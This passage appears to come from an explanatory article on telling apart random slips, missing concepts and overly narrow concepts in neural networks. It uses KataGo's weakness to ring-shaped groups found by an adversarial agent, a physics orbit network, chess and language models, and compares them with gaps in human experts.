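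| Explanation | What further tests should show |
|---|---|
| Random slip | The error often disappears on another try, and the errors have nothing in common |
| Concept absent | The network fails even on simple cases that need the concept, and hints don't help |
| Concept present but not applied | The network succeeds when asked in another way, or when researchers alter its activations |
| Concept too narrow | The network is reliable up to a boundary that people can describe, and fails beyond it |

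KataGo fits the last row best. It evaluates ordinary groups extremely well, but a single stone that closes a ring can make it misjudge the group. Training on some rings changed where these errors occur but did not eliminate them. The activations in layer 26 changed sharply when the ring closed, which casts doubt on Tseng and colleagues' stronger claim that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes at all. The network seems to register the difference but still misjudge whether the group is safe.

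It is harder to tell whether the orbit network lacks the concept of force. Internò and colleagues' probe suggests that the network had information about forces but didn't apply it to the new task, while Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a network may rely on a different concept. Researchers could test whether the network uses force by altering the activations that encode it and checking whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's law requires. Similar changes to a chess network's activations showed that it sometimes calculated the winning line and then played a safer move. With language models, researchers often only need to ask in another way. For example, some models drew the wrong grid for an image puzzle but stated its intended rule.

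A clear pattern of disagreement with an expert is evidence of a missing concept only if the expert is right. AlphaZero's disagreements with Stockfish over threatened queens looked like errors until researchers saw that both evaluations made sense. In Go, the capture shows which answer is right.

Experts have systematic gaps too. Kepler would have failed the force test, but nobody would say he didn't understand orbits. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas at first found its move in only a quarter of the puzzles. Go professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did. Ordinary adults also have trouble with some visual problems. On some *StateSight* items, fewer than 70% of the 30 participants were right, and some items were hard for both people and models.

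Researchers also searched for KataGo's weakness much harder than anyone can search for a person's. They used more than 2,200 days of processor time to train the adversary against copies of KataGo that could not learn from their defeats. A professional who lost a game to a ring would probably watch for rings in later games.
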